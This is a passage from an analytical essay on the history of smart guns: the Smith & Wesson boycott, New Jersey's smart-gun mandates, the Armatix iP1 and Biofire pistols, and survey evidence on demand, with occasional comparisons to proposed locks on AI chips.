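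The St. Louis figures imply a price of about $280 per pistol. At that price, Smith & Wesson would have needed to sell more than 140,000 extra guns a year to replace its lost US sales. That is over a quarter of all the guns Cuomo thought governments bought, so even a much firmer pledge might not have made up the loss.

Opponents also challenged the preference in court and in Congress. Seven gun makers and their trade association sued the housing department, two state attorneys general and 14 cities, according to Police Magazine's *Gun industry fights back with lawsuit against feds, two states, 14 cities* (2000). In June the House of Representatives voted 218 to 207 to bar the department from running or expanding the coalition, as News On 6's *House Chided Over Gun Vote* (2000) reported. By October no other manufacturer had signed the agreement.

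### What the critics objected to

NRA-ILA's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000) listed 14 terms of the deal that the NRA objected to. Only one mentioned smart guns, and it required the company to support legislative efforts to develop the technology. The NRA was more concerned that dealers would have to stop selling lawful guns, that buyers would face a 14-day limit on handgun purchases, and that recording the marks each gun left on its cartridge cases would indirectly create a national gun register. More broadly, it complained that the administration was using lawsuits to impose policies that Congress, state legislatures and judges had rejected.

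Gun Owners of America objected that the restrictions would apply to every brand a dealer carried. Its *Help Hostettler Overturn Clinton & Wesson* (2000) also attacked the five-member commission that would oversee the agreement, on which gun makers would choose only one member. In a long statement explaining why Beretta, a rival gun maker, would not sign, its general counsel argued that the commission would give politicians control over gun design, advertising and dealers without a vote in Congress. The statement, reprinted in NRA-ILA's *Beretta Statement On The S&W Agreement* (2000), does not mention smart guns.

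Some critics did object to the smart gun clause, including an analyst at the National Center for Policy Analysis (2000), a Dallas think tank, who warned that companies might feel pressured to sell the technology before anyone had proved it safe. The NRA's emphasis on other terms also does not show that its members would have welcomed smart guns. Critics had good reason to attack the dealer rules first, because those were an immediate problem and the smart guns were up to three years away.

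Even so, the boycott is weak evidence about demand for smart guns. Smith & Wesson had none to sell in 2000, and customers were refusing to buy its ordinary revolvers and pistols because of the agreement it had signed. Before the agreement, the company had been working on smart guns and supplying trigger locks with all its handguns, for which the Clinton administration had praised it in 1997. Neither had provoked a boycott nearly as large.

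The boycott is better evidence that a company can lose business by moving first. Anyone angry with Smith & Wesson could buy a similar pistol from Ruger or Glock, and those companies gained sales by refusing to sign. The agreement partly addressed this problem by requiring smart gun technology in existing models only if the eight largest sellers all agreed, but the dealer rules had no such condition. A chip maker that adopted a lock on its own could also lose customers to its rivals, though buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives than gun buyers did.

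The other gun makers also had a political reason to wait. In a memoir quoted in Smoking Gun, Cuomo wrote that talks with them stopped because George W. Bush might win the presidency and end the cities' lawsuits. The Bush administration backed away from the agreement in 2001, and nobody ever enforced it. In 2005 Congress gave the whole industry broad protection from such suits, so the companies that had refused to sign got much of what Smith & Wesson had bargained for.

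## New Jersey's smart gun mandate and the Armatix pistol

In December 2002, two years after the boycott of Smith & Wesson, New Jersey passed a law meant to end sales of ordinary handguns in the state. The Childproof Handgun Law would take effect only after a smart gun became available somewhere in the United States. Its sponsors, state senators Loretta Weinberg and Richard Codey, hoped it would encourage companies to develop one. But it also gave opponents a reason to keep the first smart gun out of every American gun shop, and in 2014 a backlash led two shops to drop the Armatix iP1, a German smart pistol. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the law with a much milder one, which does not yet appear to have required any dealer to stock a smart gun.

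### How the law was supposed to work

The New Jersey Legislature's 2002 law, *Chapter 130*, defined a "personalized handgun" as one with a built-in lock that worked automatically and that nobody could readily deactivate, so that the gun "may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user." Acceptable methods included fingerprint readers, radio tags and magnetic encoding. The state attorney general had to decide whether a model met this definition and whether it was as reliable as ordinary handguns, judged by the maker's own standards or, if it had none, by the industry's. The law set no limit on how often the lock could stop the owner from firing.

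The ban would then arrive in stages:

1. The attorney general had to report every six months on whether personalized handguns were available. They counted as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to a licensed dealer in any state. Prototypes did not count.
2. About two years after reporting that they were available, the attorney general would tell the State Police to list the models that dealers could sell. The police had up to six months to do so.
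3. About six months after dealers received the list, they could sell only personalized handguns and antiques. Knowingly selling any other handgun would be a crime.

The whole process would take about three years. Most people said it would begin with the first retail sale, but delivery to a dealer was enough, even if nobody bought the gun. The two-year period began only with the attorney general's report.

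The ban applied to licensed sellers, so people could keep the handguns they already had. It exempted guns for the police, the armed forces and some shooting competitions. A commission made up mostly of law enforcement officials would decide later whether smart guns were good enough for New Jersey's police. According to The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights website, Scott Bach, who ran the state's association of rifle and pistol clubs, argued that if smart guns were such a great idea, the police should not be exempt.

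A single model could trigger a ban on all ordinary handguns. The law did not require that model to be affordable, suit every kind of owner or be available in large enough numbers to supply the state. Kai Kloepfer, founder of the smart gun maker Biofire, later told a Massachusetts commission in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (2025) that a smart gun mandate would be like making the Tesla Cybertruck the only vehicle Americans could buy.

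### Why opponents wanted to stop the first sale

The Trace (2023) reported that Weinberg compared the law to requirements for seat belts and airbags. But car safety rules normally take effect on a fixed date, so nobody can delay them by keeping the first airbag off the market. New Jersey could not sensibly set a date in 2002, because no smart gun was on sale and nobody knew when one would be. The state instead made the ban depend on availability, which let opponents postpone it for as long as they could keep smart guns out of shops.

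The table compares the outcomes for a dealer, a company that makes only smart guns, and an opponent of the mandate.

| | Gun goes on sale, no mandate | Gun goes on sale, 2002 law in force | Opponents stop the sale, 2002 law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Profit on a few pistols | The same profit, minus business lost to a boycott | No profit on the pistol, but ordinary trade continues |
| Maker | Sales wherever people want the gun | Sales now and a protected market in New Jersey later, if dealers will carry the gun | No sales, and no return on development costs |
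| Opponent | Little or no loss | New Jersey bans sales of ordinary handguns, and other states may copy it | Ordinary handguns stay on sale, for the price of some emails |

For an opponent, protesting was worthwhile if

d × p × L > c

where d is how much the protest lowers the chance of a first delivery, p is the chance that a delivery leads to the ban, L is the loss from the ban, and c is the cost of protesting. Without a mandate, p is zero, and someone who merely dislikes smart guns can ignore them. With the mandate, L was large for New Jersey's gun owners. It was also significant for gun owners elsewhere who thought their own states might follow, since lawmakers had introduced similar proposals in California and in Congress. The cost could be as low as the time it took to write an angry message.

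A dealer had much more to lose. Suppose a shop makes $300 on each smart gun and a boycott costs it $30,000 in profit on everything else. It would have to sell 100 smart guns to break even. Every dealer also had a reason to let someone else go first, because the first dealer bore most of the risk. Once a delivery had met the New Jersey law's condition, the law's opponents would gain little by attacking the next shop.

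A small company that made only smart guns could in theory have profited greatly from the law, since it might have been the only seller of new handguns in New Jersey after three years. But the state has less than 3 percent of the US population, and rivals could have joined the list before the ban began. Until then, the company would also have needed dealers in the other 49 states, where a boycott could hurt it. Established makers such as Ruger and Glock had more money to develop a smart gun but less incentive, because releasing one would have helped to ban their own ordinary pistols in New Jersey.

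If a chip law likewise required a lock as soon as one manufacturer offered it, chip makers that disliked the idea would have a similar reason not to offer one.

### The iP1 in California and Maryland

The iP1 was a .22-caliber pistol that fired only when it detected a matching wristwatch by radio within about 10 inches. In February 2014 the Washington Post reported that the Oak Tree Gun Club, near Los Angeles, was selling it. The pistol and watch together cost about $1,800, according to the ABA Journal's *Smart guns worry firearms advocates, intrigue lawmakers*, and the club's owner, James Mitchell, thought the gun could revolutionize the industry.

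Gun-rights activists and customers attacked the club on Facebook and Yelp, and one wrote that it owed New Jersey an apology. The club then denied ever having offered the pistol. A Washington Post article in the Press Herald noted that the denial contradicted Mitchell's earlier comments and Armatix's photographs of the gun for sale in a cabinet at the club. If the iP1 had met New Jersey's definition, its delivery to the club would probably have triggered the law already, so the protest may have come too late to prevent that. The protest did show other dealers what reaction to expect if they offered the pistol.

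Andy Raymond, co-owner of Engage Armament in Rockville, Maryland, decided to sell the iP1 anyway. He opposed banning any kind of gun, and he hoped smart guns would attract new customers because Maryland's strict gun laws had hurt his business. He received hundreds of calls and emails (Keyes, 2014, *Under Fire, Maryland Dealer Drops Plans To Sell Smart Gun*). One person told an employee that the shop would burn down, and another told Raymond he would get what was coming to him, which he took as a death threat.

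Raymond gave up almost immediately. On the night of May 1, he recorded a video apologizing to the people of New Jersey and saying he had not known he would be "screwing you over." He stayed at the shop until 3 a.m., fearing what might happen to it, and was back on guard three hours later, according to another Washington Post report in the Press Herald.

Some of the hostility came from people who feared a national mandate, but Raymond's apology and the comment about Oak Tree suggest that the New Jersey law was a major cause. Raymond did not think the National Rifle Association was behind the attacks. He complained to Keyes that there had been no national effort to overturn Maryland's and New Jersey's gun laws, but there was one to shut him down. One likely reason is that it is easier for a few hundred callers to frighten one shopkeeper than to win the legislative majority needed to repeal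 a law.

### The attorney general's finding

Nobody knew at the time whether the iP1 would trigger the ban, because the attorney general had not ruled on it. The Brady Center, a gun-control group, sued New Jersey that May over the state's six-monthly reports, which the group said had stopped in 2003. According to Courthouse News, the acting attorney general issued a report in late November and found that no personalized handgun was available.

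The iP1 failed the definition because anyone could fire it while it was within 10 inches of the watch. It had a PIN code and a timer, but once enabled, it could not distinguish the owner from anyone else. Someone could grab the pistol and fire it near the owner's wrist, or take the watch too. The report, which The Truth About Guns quoted at length, concluded that selling the iP1 would not start the process leading to a ban.

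This was a reasonable reading of a law requiring that only an authorized or recognized user be able to fire the gun. But it was hard to reconcile with the law's list of acceptable technologies, which included radio tags. A radio tag identifies only itself, so a pistol that relies on one will fire for anyone close enough to the tag. A ring with a range of about an inch might have passed, since the shooter would practically have to be wearing it.

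The protesters had therefore driven two shops away from a pistol whose sale would not have triggered New Jersey's mandate. If the state had ruled on the iP1 earlier, Raymond could have told his callers that it was no threat to them. Not all of them would have believed him, since some readers of The Truth About Guns expected the attorney general to reverse the finding once the pistol was on sale.

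The finding did not save Armatix's American business. *German arms maker Armatix to release second smart gun in U.S.* (Mearian, 2016) reported that by October 2016 pressure from gun owners had quashed sales of the iP1, and that the company was planning a 9mm pistol with a fingerprint reader. The reader would have met the attorney general's main objection to the iP1, making the new pistol more likely to trigger the ban. Under the 2002 law, improving a smart gun's lock gave opponents more reason to fight the gun. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board wrote in *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) that, to the best of its knowledge, Armatix never sold its smart guns in the United States.

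In 2017 a security researcher cheaply defeated the iP1's lock. The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, called the pistol an "unmitigated failure." The Truth About Guns, which has a very different readership, called it an "utter failure" and cited it to argue that smart guns were still unreliable.

The broken lock mattered most to owners worried about thieves, because a small child is unlikely to carry out a technical attack. But in return for the lock's protection, all buyers had to accept some risk that the gun would wrongly refuse to fire, and now they had reason to doubt the protection too. The iP1's weakness is poor evidence about guns with different sensors, but the pistol had come closer to American shops than any other smart gun, so its failure was bound to affect the reputation of the rest. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board still listed hacking and tampering among its concerns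 in 2026.

### Attempts at repeal

Four Republicans in the New Jersey Assembly sponsored *NJ A113* (2014), a bill to repeal the sales restrictions outright, but it died. In May 2014, the day after Raymond recorded his video, Weinberg offered to ask the legislature to drop the mandate if the NRA promised not to obstruct the development and sale of smart guns. The NRA replied that it wanted full repeal. Such a promise might not have helped much anyway, because the NRA could not control what individual gun owners did. Stephen Teret, a public health expert at Johns Hopkins University who had helped with the 2002 law, said it might now be better to leave smart guns to the market.

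Weinberg and Codey then proposed replacing the ban with a requirement that dealers stock smart guns. The state senate passed their bill 22 to 15 in December 2015, according to CBS New York's *Gov. Christie Vetoes Bill Requiring NJ Retailers To Sell Smart Guns*. Governor Chris Christie, who was seeking the Republican presidential nomination, blocked it in January by declining to sign it. The NRA had testified against the bill, arguing that it replaced "one bad mandate with another," in the words of NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Governor Chris Christie Vetoes Misguided “Smart Gun” Legislation* (2016).

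Christie vetoed another version that August and sent it back to the legislature (Fox Business, *New Jersey governor vetoes bill requiring smart guns be sold*). His proposed changes would have removed both the 2002 ban and the new stocking requirement, according to NRA-ILA (2016). By then the ban's sponsors and opponents all wanted to repeal it, but it remained law for three more years because they could not agree on what, if anything, should replace it.

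Lawmakers on the sponsors' side conceded that the ban had backfired. In 2016 they said it had delayed sales of smart guns because its opponents pressured shops in other states, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Smart gun bill, ban on certain convicts owning guns vetoed*. In 2019 the New Jersey Assembly Democrats quoted a sponsor of the replacement as saying that the ban had effectively restricted access to smart guns.

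It is less clear how much of the long delay the ban caused. The Truth About Guns claimed that the law had prevented the development and sale of smart guns nationwide for 17 years. Kloepfer said it had deterred investors. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board, which has reported on the technology every year since the early 2000s, noticed that progress sped up around the time of the repeal and took this as some evidence that the mandate had been counterproductive.

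The evidence that the New Jersey law held back smart guns is good for 2014, when gun owners attacking the two shops cited it, but weaker for earlier years. Colt had given up before the law passed, and other projects depended heavily on federal money. Kloepfer founded Biofire in 2016, while the ban was still law. Seven years after its repeal, the Maryland board found only three smart handguns on sale, all from small companies, and no major manufacturer had announced plans for one. If the ban had been the main obstacle, we might expect at least one of the big companies to have returned. The ban probably made a difficult product much harder to sell, but it was not the only thing keeping smart guns off the market.

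### The 2019 law

Governor Phil Murphy signed the replacement in July 2019. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), dealers can keep selling ordinary handguns. But within 60 days after the state approves its first smart gun, every licensed dealer must stock at least one approved model, display it with a sign explaining its features, and take orders for any other approved model. A dealer who sells out has 21 days to order another. Violators face a fine of up to $500 for a first offense and up to $1,000 for a second, then a six-month license suspension for any further offense. An earlier draft exempted shops that sold no handguns, but the legislature removed the exemption, so a shop that sells only rifles and shotguns would apparently have to comply.

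The new requirement inconveniences dealers but doesn't threaten their business, as the old one did. The Trace put the number of gun shops in New Jersey at more than 300. If each bought one Biofire pistol at the basic retail price of $1,499, the total would be about $450,000. In the terms used earlier, L is now far smaller. A sale in another state, such as Maryland, no longer has any effect in New Jersey, because the requirement depends on approval by New Jersey's own commission.

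The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission has seven seats. Three are for state officials or their representatives, and the other four are for a pediatrician, a member of the gun trade or a gun-rights group, a campaigner against handgun violence, and someone with experience in radio-frequency identification or biometrics. The law allowed six months for appointments, but Governor Phil Murphy took 21, according to his office's *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission* (2021). The commission began meeting in 2022.

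The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission adopted nine standards on June 23, 2023, according to its *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023). A gun must be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone but an authorized user, which is looser than the wording the iP1 failed to meet. The lock must be permanent and difficult to deactivate. The gun must not go off when mishandled or deform when fired. Most of the other standards concern licensing, honest packaging and compliance with existing law.

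None of the nine standards limits how often the lock may refuse the gun's owner. The law required the commission to include any reliability standards in general use in the industry, but the only one the commission identified tests whether guns fire accidentally after rough handling. The Justice Department's 2016 specifications for police pistols do cap total malfunctions. New Jersey could still add a similar limit to its testing procedures, but for now a pistol could meet all nine standards without anyone measuring how often it refuses its owner.

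Margot Hirsch, president of the Smart Tech Challenges Foundation, which supports smart gun development, had complained a few weeks earlier that the commission was setting technical standards without any real experts. This was a little harsh, because one member had invented a biometric gun lock, but the missing reliability limit partly supports her complaint.

### No approved gun

The ninth standard gives manufacturers considerable control over whether the law takes effect. In May 2023 even Weinberg was unsure whether the commission could approve a gun against its maker's wishes. The standard settled the question by requiring that the manufacturer or its authorized distributor or dealer submit any application or consent to it.

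Kloepfer said in April 2025 that Biofire had not submitted its pistol for approval and would not, because forcing shops to carry it would make them less willing to support the technology. If Biofire's pistol were the first approved, every gun shop in New Jersey would at first have to stock it, so a small company is turning down a guaranteed order for several hundred guns. Biofire also had a practical reason in 2023, when Kloepfer told The Trace that the company was years away from being able to fill wholesale orders. Weinberg thought makers should concentrate on developing a good product rather than worry about whether shops had to sell it.

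*Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, 2023) announced the standards and said the commission would next design tests and an application process. The commission's web page, *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)* (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General), describes that process as still under development and shows no approved model. The 2019 law remained in the state's 2026 code, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions relative to personalized handguns; roster*, but New Jersey does not appear to have approved any gun, so the 60-day countdown has not begun. Biofire alone cannot prevent the countdown from starting, because Lodestar and Free State Firearms now offer smart guns too. If either won approval first, New Jersey's shops would have to stock that company's pistol instead.

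## Biofire and the demand for smart guns without a mandate

Biofire began taking orders for its smart pistol in April 2023, almost four years after New Jersey repealed its ban on ordinary handguns. Selling a smart gun no longer threatened anyone else's choice of weapon, so Biofire's experience is a fair test of whether the mandate had been the main obstacle. The company has delivered pistols to paying customers, which Colt and FN never did, but it has not said how many.

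### How the pistol recognizes its owner

The Biofire Smart Gun is a 9mm pistol with a fingerprint reader and an infrared camera that scans the user's face in 3D. Both start checking when someone picks up the gun, and it unlocks as soon as either recognizes an enrolled user. Infrared sensors in the grip then detect whether the user is still holding it, according to SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023), so the gun does not have to keep checking the user's identity. It locks again when it leaves the user's hand, so a thief who snatched it would have a locked gun, whereas the Armatix iP1 would have kept working near its owner's watch. Switching hands also locks the pistol until it recognizes the user again, according to *Latest smart gun technology*, a blog post by the gun-safe maker Liberty Safe.

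Biofire told The Truth About Guns that its pistol unlocks in less than a second, a looser limit than the quarter of a second the National Academy of Engineering's committee wanted. The owner can enroll up to five people, including temporary users for a day at the range. The pistol has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS, so Biofire can't disable it remotely, which should reassure buyers who fear a kill switch.

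Using two sensors reduces false refusals. Suppose the fingerprint reader wrongly refuses the owner with probability f and the camera does so with probability c. If the errors are independent, the chance that both refuse is f × c. Two sensors that each failed once in 50 times would together fail once in 2,500. But a stranger also gets two chances. If the sensors' false acceptance rates are a and b, the chance that at least one accepts a stranger is

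1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) ≈ a + b

The camera's and fingerprint reader's errors are probably not fully independent. Biofire says the camera will recognize an owner in gloves and the fingerprint reader will recognize one in a mask, but both might fail if the owner has just come in from the snow in gloves and a scarf.

If neither sensor recognizes the user, the gun stays locked. Most earlier designs added a lock to a mechanical gun, but Biofire's pistol uses electronics to fire, as the Maryland Handgun Roster Board explained in its 2025 report. A flat battery should therefore also keep it from firing. The academy's committee had accepted this kind of failure in a home gun. Biofire says the battery lasts for months in normal use. Lights on the pistol glow white while it is looking for a user and green when it is ready to fire, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire ships first smart guns to customers*,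 so an owner can at least see that the gun has not unlocked.

Electronic firing also creates a new risk. The Maryland board worried that someone could turn the pistol into a machine gun by altering its software or circuitry, much as paintball players already make their paintball guns fire automatically by replacing the circuit boards. Biofire maintains that nobody can modify the pistol to get around its sensors. The board asked for outside tests to support the company's claims about security and reliability, but Biofire could not or would not provide them.

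### The missing test results

No independent tester has published a false refusal rate for the pistol. Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric ‘Smart Gun’ reaches pre-orders* noted that Biofire had not released any failure rates of its own when orders opened. Williams (2023), in *Biofire refusing to allow independent reviews of new ‘smart gun’*, complained that customers could not try the gun before reserving one. Gun Digest's *The Biofire Smart Gun* describes a demonstration seen only over a video call.

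Reuters saw a live demonstration in which a prototype twice failed to fire for the correct user. Kai Kloepfer, Biofire's founder, blamed pre-production and prototype parts, according to Verdict. That is plausible, and two failures in a short demonstration can't establish the finished gun's failure rate. But there is no good evidence that the finished gun is more reliable. In July 2026 the Maryland Handgun Roster Board knew of no public evaluation of any smart gun since Greene's 2013 review.

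The 3,000 draws without a failure needed to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take only 50 hours at one a minute, so cost is probably not why nobody has published such a test. A sympathetic observer in KUNC's *First commercially available smart guns are available for sale in the US* (2023) thought one or two publicized cases of a gun failing to recognize its owner could kill the movement for a long time. Biofire therefore has a strong reason to test its pistol thoroughly, but also a reason to keep any imperfect results private.

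### Deliveries and finances

The pistol costs $1,499, and customers can reserve one with a refundable $149 deposit. Biofire promised to start shipping by the end of March 2024, according to Biometric Update's *US’ first biometric gun to reach buyers this month*, and the first customers received their guns that year. By then the company had raised $40 million from investors, according to Shooting News Weekly's *A Milestone Passed*. That is roughly in line with the academy's 2005 estimate of $30 million, before adjusting for inflation.

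The Truth About Guns reported that the launch edition had sold out and that the next batch was not due until early 2025, but Biofire has not disclosed the size of either batch or its total sales. It would need to sell about 27,000 pistols for its revenue to match the money it had raised, or 80,000 for its profit to match that amount, assuming a profit of $500 per pistol.

Biofire was still in business in 2026. The Maryland board approved its pistol for sale in December 2024 and reported in July 2026 that the company sold it only through its own website. That makes it harder for protesters to stop sales by frightening a single shopkeeper, as they did in Maryland in 2014.

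There is less evidence about the company's finances. Simplify's *Biofire*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists 51 to 200 employees, almost no growth in staff over the past year and $44.8 million in total funding. It also states that Biofire is taking orders for a sixth batch, due in early 2027. A waiting list could mean strong demand or slow production. The profile is not very reliable, because it reports Biofire's claim to ship to all 50 states but also states that California's handgun law still blocks the company's biggest market.

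### Two rivals

Two other small companies now sell smart pistols in the United States. The prices and most of the details below come from the Maryland board's 2026 report.

| Pistol | How it recognizes the user | Price | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | Too large and heavy to carry comfortably |
| LodeStar LNK9 | Fingerprint, with a PIN and Bluetooth | $994.99 | Maker recommends charging it every day |
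| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio tag in a ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | Ring does not identify the person wearing it |

LodeStar planned to start selling a pistol in 2022 but missed that date. It said so little afterward that in 2025 the Maryland board suspected it had given up, but in March 2026 LodeStar asked the board to approve the LNK9. The pistol has a "deep sleep" mode that extends its battery life to five days. The owner has to remember to switch it on, and an owner who forgets to charge the pistol could have a dead battery within a week.

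Free State Firearms, formerly SmartGunz, announced in April 2026 that a sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, was using the Sentry when transporting prisoners. A ring makes sense for this use because a prisoner who grabbed the officer's gun would probably not have the ring too. But the sheriff's office is small, and developers had once hoped for a large police order.

The board thought each of these guns suited only a narrow purpose. Biofire's is for the home and the shooting range, while an officer could carry the Sentry on a belt. Someone who wanted a smart gun for both purposes might need to buy two.

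### Has a smart gun ever been sold in the United States?

Greene found no smart guns on sale in the United States in 2013. Armatix tried to sell the iP1 there the following year, which casts doubt on the common claim that no smart gun has ever been sold commercially in the country.

The Maryland board believes Armatix never sold its guns in the United States. Parloff (2015), in *Smart gun leader is in chapter-11 style restructuring*, called the iP1 the only smart pistol on the market. KUNC's *Very Few Gun Owners Want To Buy A Smart Gun* (2019) said the gun had reached the US market and performed poorly with consumers, but cited a scathing National Rifle Association review as evidence rather than sales figures. These accounts could all be roughly right if Armatix offered the gun for sale and few people, if any, managed to buy it.

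The claim has been false since Biofire delivered its first pistols in 2024, regardless of what happened to the iP1. A more accurate claim is that no smart gun is known to have sold in large numbers.

### What people say they would buy

Surveys have put the share of people interested in smart guns at anywhere from 14 to 59 percent. The three best-known surveys asked different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share interested |
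|---|---|---|---|
| McKeon and Associates for NSSF, 2013 | Adults nationwide | Likelihood of buying a "smart gun" | 14% very or somewhat likely |
| *American Journal of Public Health*, 2016 | 3,949 adults, nationally representative | Willingness to choose a "childproof" gun if buying a new one | 58.8% of adults, 42.8% of gun owners |
| Johns Hopkins, conducted 2016, published 2019 | 1,444 gun owners, online | Likelihood of paying $300 extra for a smart gun | 19% extremely or somewhat likely |

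The first two results differ by 45 percentage points. Both surveys covered adults in general, so the difference probably comes mostly from the questions. The Trace (2016) pointed out that the journal's survey used the term "childproof" guns rather than "smart guns." Few people dislike the idea of protecting children, whereas "smart" may make them think of batteries and software. The journal's question was also about what people would choose if they were buying a gun. Someone who never intended to buy one could truthfully say yes to that question and still tell NSSF's pollsters they were unlikely to buy a smart gun.

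A third of gun owners in the journal's survey were undecided, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016), and 24.2 percent were unwilling. Interest was higher among adults with children at home (65 percent) than among those without (56.3 percent). It was lowest among people who owned several types of gun (35.5 percent). This matters for safety because a child in such a home who can't fire a smart gun may find a conventional one.

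NSSF (2016) accused the researchers of designing the survey to mislead the media about demand. It offered little evidence of this, and the gun makers it represents had reasons to prefer a low estimate. Stephen Teret of Johns Hopkins, who had helped with New Jersey's 2002 mandate, told the Los Angeles Times that the survey proved there was a market. That claim was too strong, because people who are willing to choose a childproof gun may not pay for one.

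The later Johns Hopkins survey is a better guide to demand because it asked gun owners about a specific price premium. The Trace's *Gun owners support smart guns but few would buy them* reported that 79 percent supported shops stocking smart guns alongside ordinary ones, but only 19 percent said they would be likely to pay an extra $300 for one. According to NSSF (2019), 5 percent were very likely to buy, and about 70 percent had concerns about reliability. In Marketplace's interview *Gun owners want smart guns on the market* (2019), Cassandra Crifasi, one of the researchers, linked these concerns to a change in why Americans own guns. Forty years earlier most had owned them for hunting, but now the main reason was self-defense, where a gun that fails to fire puts its owner in more danger.

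The 19 percent figure is probably too high for the guns now on sale. Biofire's pistol would cost $300 more than an ordinary pistol priced at about $1,200, and LodeStar's would cost $300 more than one priced at about $695. Many ordinary pistols are cheaper than either, so the premium over them is larger. People are also more likely to tell a researcher they would spend $300 than to spend it. But the 2016 respondents had no finished fingerprint pistol to judge, and good results from an independent test might persuade some who doubted the technology.

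Other research on gun locks does not settle the matter. *Firearm locking device preferences among firearm owners in the USA* systematically reviewed 38 studies published between 1996 and 2022, with samples of 16 to 6,404 people, and found their methods too varied to combine the results into a single estimate.

### Which deaths a lock could prevent

A smart gun protects people from unauthorized users, but it would not stop an adult owner from committing suicide or murder with it. Crifasi told Marketplace that the preventable injuries were mostly among people who could not buy a gun themselves.

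Accidental shootings by children are the clearest case for smart guns. Michigan Public (2023) reported more than 320 in 2022, causing 145 deaths. A reliable lock on every gun involved would have prevented nearly all of these shootings.

Suicides by children and teenagers are a larger group. According to KUNC, about 1,600 people under 18 died from gunshot wounds in 2016, and 39 percent of those deaths, or about 620, were suicides. Many of them probably used a relative's gun, but some may have had permission, and others might have found another gun or another method. If a lock had prevented all of these suicides and all 145 deaths from accidental shootings by children, it would have saved about 770 lives a year, or around 2 percent of the 33,636 annual gun deaths cited by the Los Angeles Times. The figures come from different years, so this is only a rough upper limit for these two groups.

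Making stolen guns unusable could add to the total, but it is hard to say by how much. KUNC reported in 2023 that thieves take hundreds of thousands of guns a year in the United States and that criminals use many of them in violent crimes. A thief who finds a pistol locked can steal a different one, or spend a few weeks trying to break the lock. This benefit would probably be small at first and grow as smart guns became more common and ordinary ones harder to find.

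How many lives smart guns would save also depends on who buys them. A rough estimate is

D × b × r × e

where D is the number of deaths that locks on every gun could prevent, b is the share of gun-owning homes that replace all their guns with smart ones, r is the risk in those homes compared with the average, and e is the share of unauthorized attempts that the lock stops. Suppose D is 770, 19 percent of homes switch, their risk is average, and the lock works 90 percent of the time. Smart guns would then save about 130 lives a year. If the buyers' homes had only a quarter of the average risk, the figure would fall to about 33.

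### Do likely buyers already lock up their guns?

Crifasi told KUNC that safe storage was already very common among owners who said they were likely to buy a smart gun. Among all gun owners surveyed, fewer than half kept every gun locked away or fitted with a lock. The people who most need a smart gun therefore seem less likely to buy one. A voluntary lock on AI chips could have the same problem, because the customers most willing to buy locked chips would probably be those least likely to smuggle them.

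Smart guns could still help careful owners, because safes don't always keep teenagers out. Popular Science's *Startup claims biometric scanning can make a ‘secure’ gun* cites a 2021 study in which nearly one in four adolescents said they could get to a gun in a locked safe or cabinet within five minutes. A teenager who has worked out the combination to a parent's safe would still not have the parent's fingerprint to unlock a smart gun kept inside.

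Biofire's marketing may encourage owners to give up one of those layers. The Maryland board, of which Crifasi is now a member, noted that Biofire advertises its pistol as one that owners can keep in the open in a living room. That would be a clear improvement for a buyer who had kept an ordinary loaded gun in a drawer. But a buyer who had used a safe would be replacing it with an electronic lock that no independent tester has publicly evaluated, and the house might become more dangerous. Biofire also advises parents to treat every firearm, even a smart gun, as loaded and unlocked, which is good advice but hard to reconcile with advertising the pistol as one to keep in the open.

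Even strong sales would take years to have much effect, because ordinary guns last for decades and buying a smart gun does not remove the old ones from the house. Crifasi told The Trace that any benefits would take a long time to filter through the market. A policymaker who wanted faster results could require owners to lock up the guns they already have, an alternative Crifasi raised with KUNC.

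## Seat-belt interlocks, car immobilisers and phone activation locks

Smart guns have found few buyers, but immobilisers and phone activation locks, which keep thieves from using what they steal, are now in nearly every new car in Europe and most new smartphones. Seat-belt interlocks, which US regulators required in 1974 cars, made drivers so angry that Congress ended the requirement after 14 months. The three locks differ in who benefits, how often they interrupt normal use, how much harm a false refusal does, and whether companies had adopted them before a law required it.

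### The car that would not start

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the US Department of Transportation, cited an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 traffic deaths in 1972. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, preferred airbags, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. In 1970 it had rejected interlocks as inconvenient and possibly unsafe.

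Ford resisted the airbag rule and instead offered an interlock, which would keep the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. According to a history from IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers, a congressman claimed that NHTSA accepted the idea after the White House intervened on Ford's behalf. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors asked the agency to drop it because they feared that unreliable interlocks would annoy customers. NHTSA called their concerns speculative and required interlocks in nearly all new cars from August 15, 1973.

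A sensor in the seat detected the driver. A logic circuit then allowed the starter motor to run only if the driver had pulled out or buckled the belt after sitting down. The order mattered because drivers of earlier cars had silenced a warning buzzer by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat.

The interlock got more people to wear belts. In February 1974, Westefeld and Phillips's observers in 19 cities found that 64 percent of people in the front seats of 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with about 3 percent in 1973 cars, which had only a light and a buzzer. The 1974 cars also had a new belt that joined the two straps, which explains part of the difference. By the end of the year, 51 percent of people in 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars.

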